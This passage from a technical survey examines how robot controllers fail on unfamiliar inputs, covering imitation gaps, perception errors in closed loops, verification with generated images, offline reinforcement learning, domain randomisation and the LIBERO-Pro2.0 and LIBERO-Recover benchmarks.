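The teacher never needs to search, so its runs contain no searching for the student to imitate. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about a robot that lacks the demonstrator's sense of touch. Memory alone would not help the student in the corridor. The teacher keeps walking in its first direction in every demonstration, so a student with memory could learn to do the same. That student would reach an empty end in half its runs, which is out-of-distribution. DAgger would add labels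 for that position, but the teacher's labels in the middle of the corridor would still depend on a goal the student cannot see.

The student can match the teacher exactly if its own observation $o^S$ already contains everything that affects the teacher's choice. *RAIL* (2026) states this as a condition on the teacher's observation $o^T$:

$$p(a\mid o^T,o^S)=p(a\mid o^S)$$

When the condition fails, according to *RAIL*, the resulting errors can take the student into unfamiliar states from which it does not recover.

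One remedy is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the teacher and student together and lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would take. A teacher trained this way might pass an obstacle at a distance where the student's camera can see it. This method requires a teacher that engineers can retrain, so recordings of people cannot serve as the teacher. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* keeps the demonstrations and adds assumptions about how much to penalize exploration, so that the controller can determine when to search. Many earlier methods need rewards while the controller practises, and a physical robot often has no such signal.

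### How far the simulated results carry over

By definition, a deterministic controller without memory produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, on any machine. But sensor noise means that a real camera never produces exactly the same image twice, so a robot stuck at a door may eventually do something different. There is no guarantee that this will happen or that the new action will be the right one.

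The size of the effects is harder to generalize. De Haan and colleagues inserted the false cue themselves, and Wen and colleagues hid information by deleting velocities. On a physical robot, images can contain unintended evidence of past actions, such as the position of the arm. The type of controller also matters. Wen and colleagues measured copying in regression clones, but Torne and colleagues did not find the same in diffusion controllers.

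Simulation can also make the problem look milder than it is. Sobol Mark and colleagues report that plain history hurt performance very noticeably on their physical robots, but in their simulated tasks it fell well short of the ideal without failing outright. Torne and colleagues found that past-token prediction performed best in both settings, but it succeeded almost every time on their two long simulated tasks and in only 70% of physical runs.

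Ghosh and colleagues' argument has the least physical evidence, because their experiments used photographs and games. In those experiments, a controller that guesses wrong loses a point and can try again. A robot that pulls hard on a push door may damage the handle or its own gripper, and it can switch to pushing only if its sensors show that pulling failed.

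## Analysis of perception errors inside the loop

A controller can also fail when the camera image contains everything it needs, because the network extracts the wrong information from it. In many robots, a perception network estimates a few quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a separate control law turns them into an action. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes the estimate as $y=g(x)+v$, where $g(x)$ is the true quantity in state $x$ and $v$ is the perception error. A control law $u=-0.6y$ then adds $-0.6v$ to the correct action. The visual layers of an end-to-end controller can make similar errors, but the controller maps pixels directly to actions, so engineers have no estimate to check and the error shows up only in the action.

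Random sensor noise, such as grain in a dim image, changes from frame to frame, so its effects partly cancel out, and averaging several frames reduces it. On an unfamiliar scene, a network is more likely to make a systematic error. Because the frames are nearly the same, the error is nearly the same in each, and averaging does not remove it.

Systematic errors can also depend on where the robot is. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that when one robot follows another by camera, the follower's estimate becomes much less certain as the leader nears the edge of the image. If the follower turns late, the leader can end up near that edge, which makes the next estimate worse.

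### Why average accuracy says little

The unstable cart from the feedback-loop proofs shows how misleading a test-set average can be. Its position follows $x'=1.1x+u$, where $u$ is now −0.6 times the estimated position. With perfect estimates, the distance from the target halves at every step.

Suppose one perception network always overestimates the position by 0.1, while another outputs a tenth of the true position. On test images spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average error is 0.1 for the constant overestimate and 0.045 for the shrunken estimate. With the constant overestimate, the cart settles 0.12 from the target. With the shrunken estimate, it follows $x'=1.1x-0.06x=1.04x$, so its distance from the target grows by 4% at every step, even though this network has less than half the average test error of the other.

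Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found the same kind of mismatch in driving networks. Prediction error on recorded data did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two networks with identical error could drive very differently, partly because the same error matters more in some places than in others. Choosing better test data and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably.

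### A bound for the cart

A limit on the error at each position is more useful than an average. Suppose all the training images show the cart at the target, the error there is at most 0.1, and the limit rises by $s$ for each unit of distance. The error is then at most $0.1+s|x|$, and the next position satisfies

$$|x'|\le 0.5|x|+0.6\,(0.1+s|x|)=(0.5+0.6s)|x|+0.06$$

For $s=0.5$, the factor multiplying $|x|$ is 0.8, and the cart settles within 0.3 of the target because $0.8\times0.3+0.06=0.3$. In general, it settles within $0.06/(0.5-0.6s)$ of the target, which is 0.12 for $s=0$, 0.75 for $s=0.7$ and 3 for $s=0.8$. Above $s=0.83$, the factor exceeds 1 and the analysis gives no bound.

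The cart does not always run away in that case. It does when the network outputs a tenth of the position, which gives $s=0.9$. A network that overestimates the position by 90% also has $s=0.9$, but its cart follows $x'=1.1x-1.14x=-0.04x$ and is almost back at the target after one step. The inequality uses only the size of the error, so its limit is set by the worse direction.

The bound can also fail if engineers measured $s$ only within a distance of 1 from the target. The limit of 3 for $s=0.8$ is then not guaranteed, because the cart may leave the region where the measurement applies. For a cart that starts at the target, the argument holds only if the limit is at most 1, which requires $s\le0.73$.

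### Guarantees that hold near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved a general version of this result for linear systems with known dynamics. Write $R_0$ for the largest error on the training images and $S$ for the rate at which the error can grow with distance from a training state. This rate must hold up to some distance $r$. Let $D$ be the distance the robot would stray from the training states with perfect perception, and $G$ the largest deviation that perception errors of size 1 can cause. The robot stays within $r$ of the training states if

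$$G\le\frac{1-D/r}{S+R_0/r}$$

The proof relies on perception errors being small while the robot is near its training states, and on the robot staying near those states while the errors are small. The condition makes $G$ small enough for both to hold at once. For the cart, $G=0.6/(1-0.5)=1.2$, and with $R_0=0.1$, $r=1$ and $D=0$ the condition again gives $S\le0.73$.

Dean and colleagues also show that for some systems the requirement that $S$ be less than $1/G$ cannot be relaxed. The cart is one of them, since it does not settle when the estimate falls short of its position by 83% or more.

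Engineers can choose a control law with a smaller $G$. If the cart used −1.1 times the estimate, $G$ would fall to 1.1 and the analysis would allow $s$ up to 0.91. But random errors of ±0.1, independent at each step, would then produce a typical deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.07. A control law that works well against random noise may therefore work poorly against errors that grow with distance.

One set of the paper's simulations compared control laws using dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The perception system was either a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images or a program that matched each image to a database of about 200 reference images. Standard control laws, including one designed for random noise, took the vehicle away from the training positions until perception failed. Control laws designed to meet the condition kept the vehicle close to those positions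 over 200 runs. The vehicle moved according to simple linear equations, so its motion was much less realistic than the images.

Determining $S$ is harder than using it. To estimate it, Dean and colleagues sample images densely around each training state, take the steepest growth in error, and add a margin that relies on a further smoothness assumption. The number of samples in a regular grid rises exponentially with the number of state variables. They also warn that standard resampling methods can fail to estimate a worst case even when they estimate an average well.

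A more basic limit is that the main theorem treats the image as a fixed function of the robot's state, so an image can be unfamiliar only if the state is. If a truck parks beside the road after training, the image changes even when the car is in a state it visited during training, and the distance to the nearest training state is still zero. The paper allows for some image variation, such as random pixel noise, but only if the perception network's response to it is bounded.

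*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* uses conformal prediction on held-out examples to replace the worst-case error limit with one that holds with a chosen probability. This limit can vary across the state space, which suits errors that grow near the edge of an image. But the usual guarantee assumes that later examples resemble the held-out ones, so it offers little protection against a new kind of scene.

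### A proof about taxiing with generated images

A verifier, a program that proves properties of a system, can compute a control law's outputs for a set of positions, but not a camera's, because no formula gives every image the camera might record at a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images.

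The test system, TaxiNet, steers a simulated Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s. A program reduces each image from a camera on the right wing to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The perception network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, $\hat p$, in metres and its heading error, $\hat\theta$, in degrees. The steering angle is $\phi=-0.74\hat p-0.44\hat\theta$, so misjudging the position by 1 m changes the steering angle by 0.74 degrees.

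Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator took the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. They trained a smaller network to imitate this generator and connected its output to the perception network, forming a single network that maps the four numbers to a steering angle.

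The analysis divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then determined which cells the aircraft might enter next. Each step rounds outward to whole cells, so the analysis includes every position the model allows but may also include some the aircraft could never reach.

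The analysis proved that, with generated images, the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outward. From anywhere within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the aircraft reached a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

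The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To check coverage, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. This revealed that an alternative generator had mostly lost the centreline dashes. The check cannot detect anything missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch starting about 300 metres down the runway. The researchers also found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced defective images, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. They report that this caused little loss of coverage.

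### Searching for starts that end off the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for failures of a TaxiNet controller instead of proving their absence. They used a different perception network, which took 360 by 200 pixel colour images, and a different part of the same runway, from 100 to 250 metres along it. The aircraft's state had three variables because it included position along the runway.

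They placed a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over these states, rendered the simulator's image at each point and recorded the steering command. They then used a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work backwards from the edge of the runway and find all the starting states that lead there. The search took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a separate run from each grid point would have taken 67.5 days, because every run needs many new images.

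To isolate the effect of vision, they repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. Some starts fail even then, because the aircraft is too close to the edge to turn back in time. The additional failures with the real network had several visual causes:

- Near the edge of the runway with the nose pointing outward, the image showed little of the runway, and the network misjudged the position badly.
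- More starts failed to the right of the centreline than to the left. The camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from there.
- About 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same start.
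- At night, some starts near the left edge failed because the centreline was too dark.

Darkness also helped in one place, which an engineer who assumed that night is always harder would not have predicted. The side marking was invisible at night, so the aircraft taxied safely from the starting position from which it had failed in the morning. When the researchers blended the bright morning marking into the night image, the position error grew with the marking's brightness.

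Random testing could easily miss the marking, since it took an average of 145 simulated runs to find this failure once. The grid search can also miss a failure that occurs only between grid points, because it approximates the unsafe region from images at those points. A failure it does find is easy to confirm by simulating the run.

The same method found failures in a wheeled indoor robot whose network outputs points to drive towards. From some starting positions, the network output points inside a wall, but it output sensible ones after the researchers recoloured that wall to match another. The robot also drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), extends the search to different lighting and weather, and uses the failures to retrain the controller and to trigger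 a fallback.

These failures do not contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, because the two studies used different networks and different stretches of runway. But the proof could not have covered the marking 110 metres along the runway, because Katz and colleagues' generator never received images from there. Some of the failures may also not be out-of-distribution. Chakraborty and Bansal do not report how often such markings appeared in the training images, and failures on markings that were rare in training would look the same as failures on markings that were absent.

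### From taxiing to emergency braking

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate points in images, notes that few closed-loop studies handle camera images directly. Those that do have made considerable progress since TaxiNet. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the error from rounding to whole cells by analysing several steps at once. For TaxiNet, the computed region where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells under the older method to 240.

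They also introduced a harder test, in which a simulated car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, and the verifier proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided. When the verifier analysed only one step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even where the car was barely moving and almost 60 m from the stationary vehicle. If the car could move even slightly into a neighbouring cell, the verifier treated that whole cell as reachable, and after enough steps the reachable cells included a collision.

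Reducing the controller's rate from 20 to 5 decisions per second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the analysis rounded less often. The car braked slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells. A large undecided region can therefore result more from the analysis method than from the controller.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved all 10,000 cells of this test, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes from the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Much of the gain came from also working backwards from the collision. Most of the crashes would happen even with perfect perception, because at the model's maximum deceleration of 7.93 m/s², the car cannot stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

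For colour images, they replaced the GAN with an image generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. A proof for a range of these inputs therefore covers a stated range of conditions, whereas a GAN's random inputs don't correspond to specific conditions. Within 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes starting from another 3,498. Nearly all the remaining 1,825 were still queued for analysis.

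This result used a simpler perception network than the original colour test did. The simpler network's average distance error was 0.384 m, compared with 0.166 m for the original. However, in about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a network that is more accurate on average and one that is easier to verify.

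### How the proofs depend on the models

An image generator can produce realistic images and still misrepresent how the controller behaves. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a generator for use with end-to-end controllers. The first rewarded accurate pixels, with extra weight on pixels that affected the controller. The second also rewarded images that led the controller to the same action as the real image. In MountainCar, a simulated control task, the first method had slightly lower pixel error, but its runs differed from the real ones by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 0.07% for the second.

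Their generator outputs only one image for each state. This makes the analysis tighter but leaves out changes in lighting or background. The generator of Akinwande and colleagues includes such changes, and their proof lets the conditions change at every step, which is more variation than a real car is likely to face. The proof still does not cover an object that was absent from the generator's training images. Both groups acknowledge that their proofs apply to the system with generated images, and that only measurements connect this system to one with the original camera. Those measurements also used simulated images.

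The model of motion limits the proofs in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues set outside disturbances to zero and use fixed equations for both taxiing and braking. A crosswind on the runway or a worn brake would invalidate the proof even if every image were familiar. Verifiers can include some of this variation, but this makes verification harder. In their own braking test, Geng and colleagues let brake strength and the car's natural deceleration vary within set ranges. Their method left 56% of the starting conditions undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 1% after 400 seconds for MountainCar, where only position and speed varied.

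## Simulation tests with changed scenes and dynamics

A simulation test covers only the cases researchers choose, whereas a verifier has to account for every motion its model allows. The test proves nothing about other cases, but researchers can easily change the robot's weight, the floor, the camera or the object on the table. Most reinforcement learning for robots takes place in simulation, so researchers can test a controller in the simulator it was trained in and know exactly what they have changed.

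### High values for untried actions

Reinforcement learning has a source of error that behaviour cloning lacks. Many of its methods train a second network to estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the robot received and $s'$ is the state it reached. The maximum runs over all possible actions $a'$, including those that nobody has tried in $s'$. For those actions the network's output is an extrapolation.

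Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates biases the result upward. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.5 on average, and it goes into the target. The error then passes back to earlier states. If every step adds an error of $b$, the total approaches $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100b$ for $\gamma=0.99$. Training also adjusts the controller to choose the action with the highest estimate, so it favours the actions whose values are most overestimated.

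A robot that keeps practising corrects many of these errors, because when it tries an overestimated action, it receives a low reward and the estimate falls. It can't correct them this way if it learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup compared two controllers of the same design on simulated walking and hopping robots. One chose the robot's actions as it learned. The other learned from the same experience without choosing any actions, and it did much worse. Training on recordings of a skilled controller did not solve the problem either, because the learner moved away from the skilled actions towards others whose value it overestimated. The researchers called this extrapolation error and addressed it by restricting the learner to actions similar to the recorded ones.

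Restricting one action at a time may not be enough. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares the problem to a drone that flies straight because the next metre is clear, then finds itself too close to a tree to turn. In the same way, a controller can take a familiar action that leads to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. Kang's method gives each state and action a score $G$ that looks ahead:

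$$G(s,a)=\max\Bigl\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G\bigl(f(s,a),a'\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here $P$ is the density of the training data and $f$ gives the next state. The score is high if the data are sparse at $(s,a)$, or if the robot will later reach a region where they are sparse whatever it does. The controller may choose only actions whose score is below a limit.

A simulated one-legged hopper fell when the limit was too loose, stood still when it was too strict, and hopped to its target when it was in between. The method improved on one-step restrictions in several simulated tasks, but it has to learn $G$ from the same limited data, so $G$ can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

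### Changes in weight, friction and delay

A change in dynamics, such as wear in the drone's actuators, may not be visible in any camera image. The unstable cart from earlier illustrates the effect of such changes. It follows $x'=1.1x+u$, and its controller uses $u=-0.6x$, which halves the distance to the target at every step.

Suppose the cart becomes lighter, so that each action has twice the effect. It then follows $x'=1.1x-1.2x=-0.1x$ and settles even faster. Suppose instead that its weight is normal but the controller receives each position one step late. The cart now swings back and forth, but the swings shrink by about 23% per step. An engineer who tested each change separately would conclude that the controller tolerates both. With both changes together, the cart follows

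$$x_{t+1}=1.1x_t-1.2x_{t-1}$$

and its swings grow by about 10% per step.

Early tests on simulated robots changed one thing at a time. In *EPOpt* (2016), Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues trained each hopper controller at a single torso mass and found that performance dropped when the mass changed. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained some robots on flat ground and others on courses with hurdles, then tested both with altered friction, rubble, tilted ground or weaker motors. The robots trained with hurdles did notably better in some of these tests, even though hurdles have no obvious connection with a weak motor. Varied training can therefore help with changes it did not include, but these results don't show how to predict when it will.

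Methods designed for robustness do not always improve it. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied physical properties of simple simulated systems within and beyond the ranges used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning generalised better than the specialised methods they tested.

### Searches for falls

When a robot rarely falls, finding a failure by random testing takes many runs. If a controller fails on average once in 100,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 random runs will include no failure.

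Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used weaker versions of a controller from earlier in training to help find conditions in which the finished one fails. A simulated humanoid falls much more often early in training, so those runs contain many examples of failure. The researchers trained a network on these runs to predict which conditions lead to failure, then tested the finished controller mainly under those conditions. They could still estimate the overall failure rate by correcting for how often they had chosen each condition. This method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. It works best when the finished controller fails in conditions where its earlier versions also failed, and it could be slow to find a weakness that appeared only late in training.

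A search can also find disturbances to apply during a run. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary to make four-legged robots fall by applying a sequence of small disturbances to their sensor readings, commands and bodies. Even controllers considered state of the art for robustness failed. The researchers confirmed the approach on a physical robot and used the failures to retrain the controller.

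These falls show that the controller has a weakness, but not how often it would matter, since a well-timed series of pushes may be very unlikely on an ordinary walk. The more useful finding for an engineer is that a controller can pass many random tests with stronger pushes and still fall when weaker ones come in the wrong order.

### What domain randomisation covers

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Before each training run, the simulator draws properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay from chosen ranges. If $\xi$ stands for one such set of properties, training maximises the average

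$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\bigl[J_\xi(\theta)\bigr]$$

where $J_\xi(\theta)$ is the expected reward with those properties. Inputs that were out-of-distribution become part of the training distribution.

Suppose the effect of an action on the cart varies between half and twice its normal size, and the delay is either zero or one step. A controller of the form $u=-gx$ keeps the cart stable in all these cases only if $g$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. With $g=0.4$ the cart is stable in every case, but it moves more slowly under normal conditions, where the distance shrinks by 30% per step instead of 50%.

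Outside the randomised range, the new controller can even be worse than the original. If a heavy load cuts the effect of an action to a fifth, the cart with $g=0.4$ follows $x'=1.02x$ and moves slowly away from its target. The original controller, with $g=0.6$, would still bring it back, since $x'=0.98x$. Randomisation made the controller gentler because the chosen range included strong responses and delays, but a heavy load requires stronger actions.

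A controller with memory can avoid some of this compromise by inferring the load from how the cart responds, but it learns to infer only properties that varied in training. For example, a robot trained in a simulator with only rigid floors cannot learn about carpet, no matter how widely the friction varies.

Work on agile humanoid robots has run into both limits. *ASAP* (2025) argues that randomisation often produces over-cautious controllers. It used recordings of a robot's actual movements to train a network that corrected the simulator's actions until the simulated movements matched, then retrained the controller in the corrected simulator. The retrained controller followed the intended movements more accurately than controllers trained with randomisation. However, the correction network learned from recorded movements, so it has its own training distribution. Even a randomised simulator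 can reward behaviour that works only in simulation. In *Emergent Dexterity*, for example, controllers trained from some random seeds learned to drop and catch a peg.

### Forty-two changes to tabletop tasks

Most large simulation benchmarks for robot arms test controllers that learned from demonstrations. One of the most widely used is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Many controllers now complete these tasks almost every time, but LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes.

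*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) keeps the goals of these tasks but changes the conditions. The 22 changes made before a run include moving the target object, adding clutter, shifting a camera, delaying the controller and rewording the instruction. The 20 made during a run include moving the object as the arm approaches, cutting off a camera and holding the gripper open during its first grasp. The researchers used six rounds of human review to check that the robot could still complete the changed tasks.

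The tests covered 17 controllers on eight tasks, using the trained weights released by each controller's developers. Without changes, the controllers succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs. Changes made before a run lowered average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, to between 33.9% and 71.2%. Changes made during a run lowered success by 16.7 to 32.5 points, to between 35.3% and 81.8%.

Most of these controllers are pretrained. Many are vision-language-action models, and others build on networks that predict how a scene will develop. Pretrained controllers therefore also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark cannot show whether pretraining reduces the problem, because that would require comparing controllers that differ only in their starting weights.

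The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the controllers. The last three columns give averages over the four task groups for three of the changes made before a run.

| Controller | No change | All changes before the run | All changes during the run | Camera shifted | Image degraded | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 | 6.3 | 80.9 | 93.3 |
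| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 86.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 16.3 | 95.8 | 85.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 15.4 | 94.2 | 66.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 89.2 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 76.7 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 60.4 |

Success under normal conditions does not reliably predict the other results in the table. FastWAM beats π0.5 when nothing changes, but π0.5 does better on average under both kinds of change. MolmoAct2 and OpenVLA-OFT perform almost equally well under normal conditions but differ by 12 points when the scenes change.

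The size of a drop in success rate can also mislead. Changes made beforehand lower π0's success rate by 25.1 percentage points, the smallest drop of any model tested, partly because π0 had the lowest success rate to begin with. That drop is 39% of its original success rate, whereas MolmoAct2's drop of 26.0 points is 27% of its original rate.

Single changes produce much sharper contrasts. Degraded images hardly affect most of these controllers but reduce FastWAM's success rate to almost zero. A shifted camera reduces π0.5's success rate to zero in all four groups of tasks, while the older and generally weaker π0 succeeds nearly as often as before. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT makes it much less sensitive to a shifted camera, but it then fails almost every time something hides the target. These failures may occur because a wrist camera can often see around an obstacle. But an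 engineer could hardly have predicted the overall pattern from success rates under normal conditions alone.

One change, which imposes a fixed delay or alters how often the controller acts, affected nearly all 17 controllers. Fifteen succeeded in at most 5% of runs with this change, while X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%.

The benchmark does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, so it complements the tests on walking robots. It also moves objects to new places without simulating the forces of a fall. It has only eight tasks, so small differences between average scores may not hold on other tasks.

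### Grasping after the object has gone

Before the main tests, the researchers noticed odd behaviour in controllers that did very well on the original LIBERO. When they replaced or removed the target object, the arm still performed its usual grasp. When they moved the object, the arm went to the object's usual position in training. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

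*LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that these observations "do not by themselves establish memorization" as the cause. A controller could produce the same grasp by replaying a particular demonstration, as the diffusion controller in the cup experiment seemed to do. It could also have learned a general movement that depends mostly on the arm's position and very little on the camera. Or it could be recognising the familiar table and basket and inferring where the soup should be.

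Both explanations predict that the gripper will close on nothing, but they predict different arm movements. A controller that replays demonstrations should stay close to one of them even from a new starting position, whereas one that has learned a general movement should adapt its path. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the movements with the training data and change one input at a time.

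Rewording the instruction lowered most controllers' performance only slightly, but the tests with meaningless instructions also cast doubt on this apparently good result. In LIBERO, the task is often clear from the scene, so a controller that ignores the instruction would pass the rewording test.

### Experiments with frozen images

To find out whether controllers use new images after a change, the researchers temporarily froze the camera image. The freeze began just before the change and lasted for one-eighth of the number of decisions in a normal run. For each of five controllers, they measured how many percentage points higher the success rate was with live images than with frozen ones. Write $B_1$ for this benefit in runs with a change and $B_0$ for the benefit in ordinary runs. The feedback gain is then

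$$G=B_1-B_0$$

The gain is the improvement in success rate from using live instead of frozen images after a change, minus the same improvement in ordinary runs. A negative value means that live images helped less after the change, though they may still have helped. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and 0.0% with frozen ones, a difference of 5.4 points. In ordinary runs, the rates were 97.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 51.5 points. The gain is therefore $5.4-51.5=-46.1$ points.

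Average gains from live images were negative for all five controllers, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. But after the simulator put down an object the arm was carrying, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of runs with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it clearly used the camera images. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, live images lowered the success rate from 41.3% to 21.1% for π0.5 and from 50.0% to 9.0% for Cosmos Policy. In these cases the new image may have disturbed the controller more than the obstacle did, although the experiment does not establish the cause.

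Another experiment paused the arm after the change. Pausing raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five controllers but lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT, which also did badly when its images froze briefly in an ordinary run. With the pause, the other four roughly matched their normal success rates after almost every kind of change. A pause cannot teach a controller to handle a moved object, so they may have recovered because the disturbance had passed by the time the arm resumed. The result is therefore weak evidence that waiting would help when the change is permanent.

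### Combined changes and extra training

Robot arms, like the cart, can fail under a combination of changes that they can handle one by one. One change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* alters the fit between an object and its container, and another alters colours and surface appearance. Five controllers succeeded in 69.6% to 87.5% of runs with the altered fit and in 86.7% to 99.2% with the altered appearance. With both changes, they succeeded in 9.2% to 12.9% of runs, compared with the roughly 63% to 87% expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

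All five controllers scored close to 12.5%, the score a controller would get by always completing one of the eight tasks and never the others. Such close agreement may mean that the combined scenes are unusually difficult in themselves. The human review covered the 1,648 tasks with single changes, so it may have missed a combination that left an object almost impossible to insert. Other pairs of changes did little extra harm. With degraded images and a reworded instruction, four of the five controllers still succeeded in more than 82% of runs.

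The researchers also tried to make π0.5 more robust through training, much as domain randomisation does in reinforcement learning. They trained it on 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 that included five kinds of change, then tested it on tasks that appeared only in the ordinary ones. Average success under the five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with shifted cameras.

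What the controller learned from the changed scenes therefore carried over to other tasks, but much more for some kinds of change than for others. The paper suggests that a moved camera is harder because the controller must relearn how positions in the image relate to movements of the arm. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so it doesn't show how the controller would handle other kinds.

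### After the robot's own mistakes

Experimenters made the changes described so far, but a controller can also create unfamiliar situations itself, for example by knocking over a bowl with a clumsy grasp. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 such situations from failed runs of six kinds of controller. A vision-language model located the moment of failure in each video, and the researchers restored the simulator to that point. Controllers then had to complete the original task from there.

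The situations have four levels of difficulty. At the first and easiest level, the object is still in place and the robot only has to try again. At the second, the object has shifted slightly and the robot must adapt its grasp. At the third, the robot must restore an object before it can continue, such as by setting a fallen bowl upright. At the fourth and hardest, it must clear away something that the original task did not involve.

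Across the six controllers and the groups of tasks, success rates ranged from 7.4% to 56.9% at the easiest level. At the hardest level, they never exceeded 12.4%, and on the largest group of tasks they were zero for every controller. The decline was not uniform. Two controllers, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, have identical values in seven of 16 table entries, including all four levels on the largest group, which suggests an error in the table. The broad difference between easy and hard cases does not depend on those two controllers.

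OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary LIBERO runs and in 20.8% of recovery runs. The recovery benchmark consists of situations in which controllers of this type had already failed. It leaves out the small errors that they corrected on their own, so 20.8% is not the share of all its errors that OpenVLA-OFT recovers from.

Liu and colleagues also compared performance before and after each failure. Averaged over the controllers, success fell from 38.3% to 5.0% on one group of tasks and from 15.0% to 6.7% on another. This resembles compounding error, since repeated attempts can move objects further from anything in the demonstrations. But the low success rates before the failure suggest that some runs were already going badly before anything visibly went wrong.

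Human operators then recorded 3,184 examples of recovery. Training on them raised OpenVLA-OFT's success in recovery runs from 20.8% to 25.4%, while its success in ordinary runs went from 97.1% to 96.6%. A second controller, GR00T N1.5, gained 3.4 points in recovery runs and 0.7 in ordinary ones. Knowing what to do from a failed state seems to be of limited use if the controller does not recognise that it has failed. Giving OpenVLA-OFT the first image of the task as a reference helped more than the 3,184 examples did, and raised recovery to 26.8%. With that image, the controller can compare the scene as it is with the scene as it was. (Recovery also fell as controllers carried out longer action chunks, whereas *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found no steady effect of chunk length.)

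### Changes with little effect

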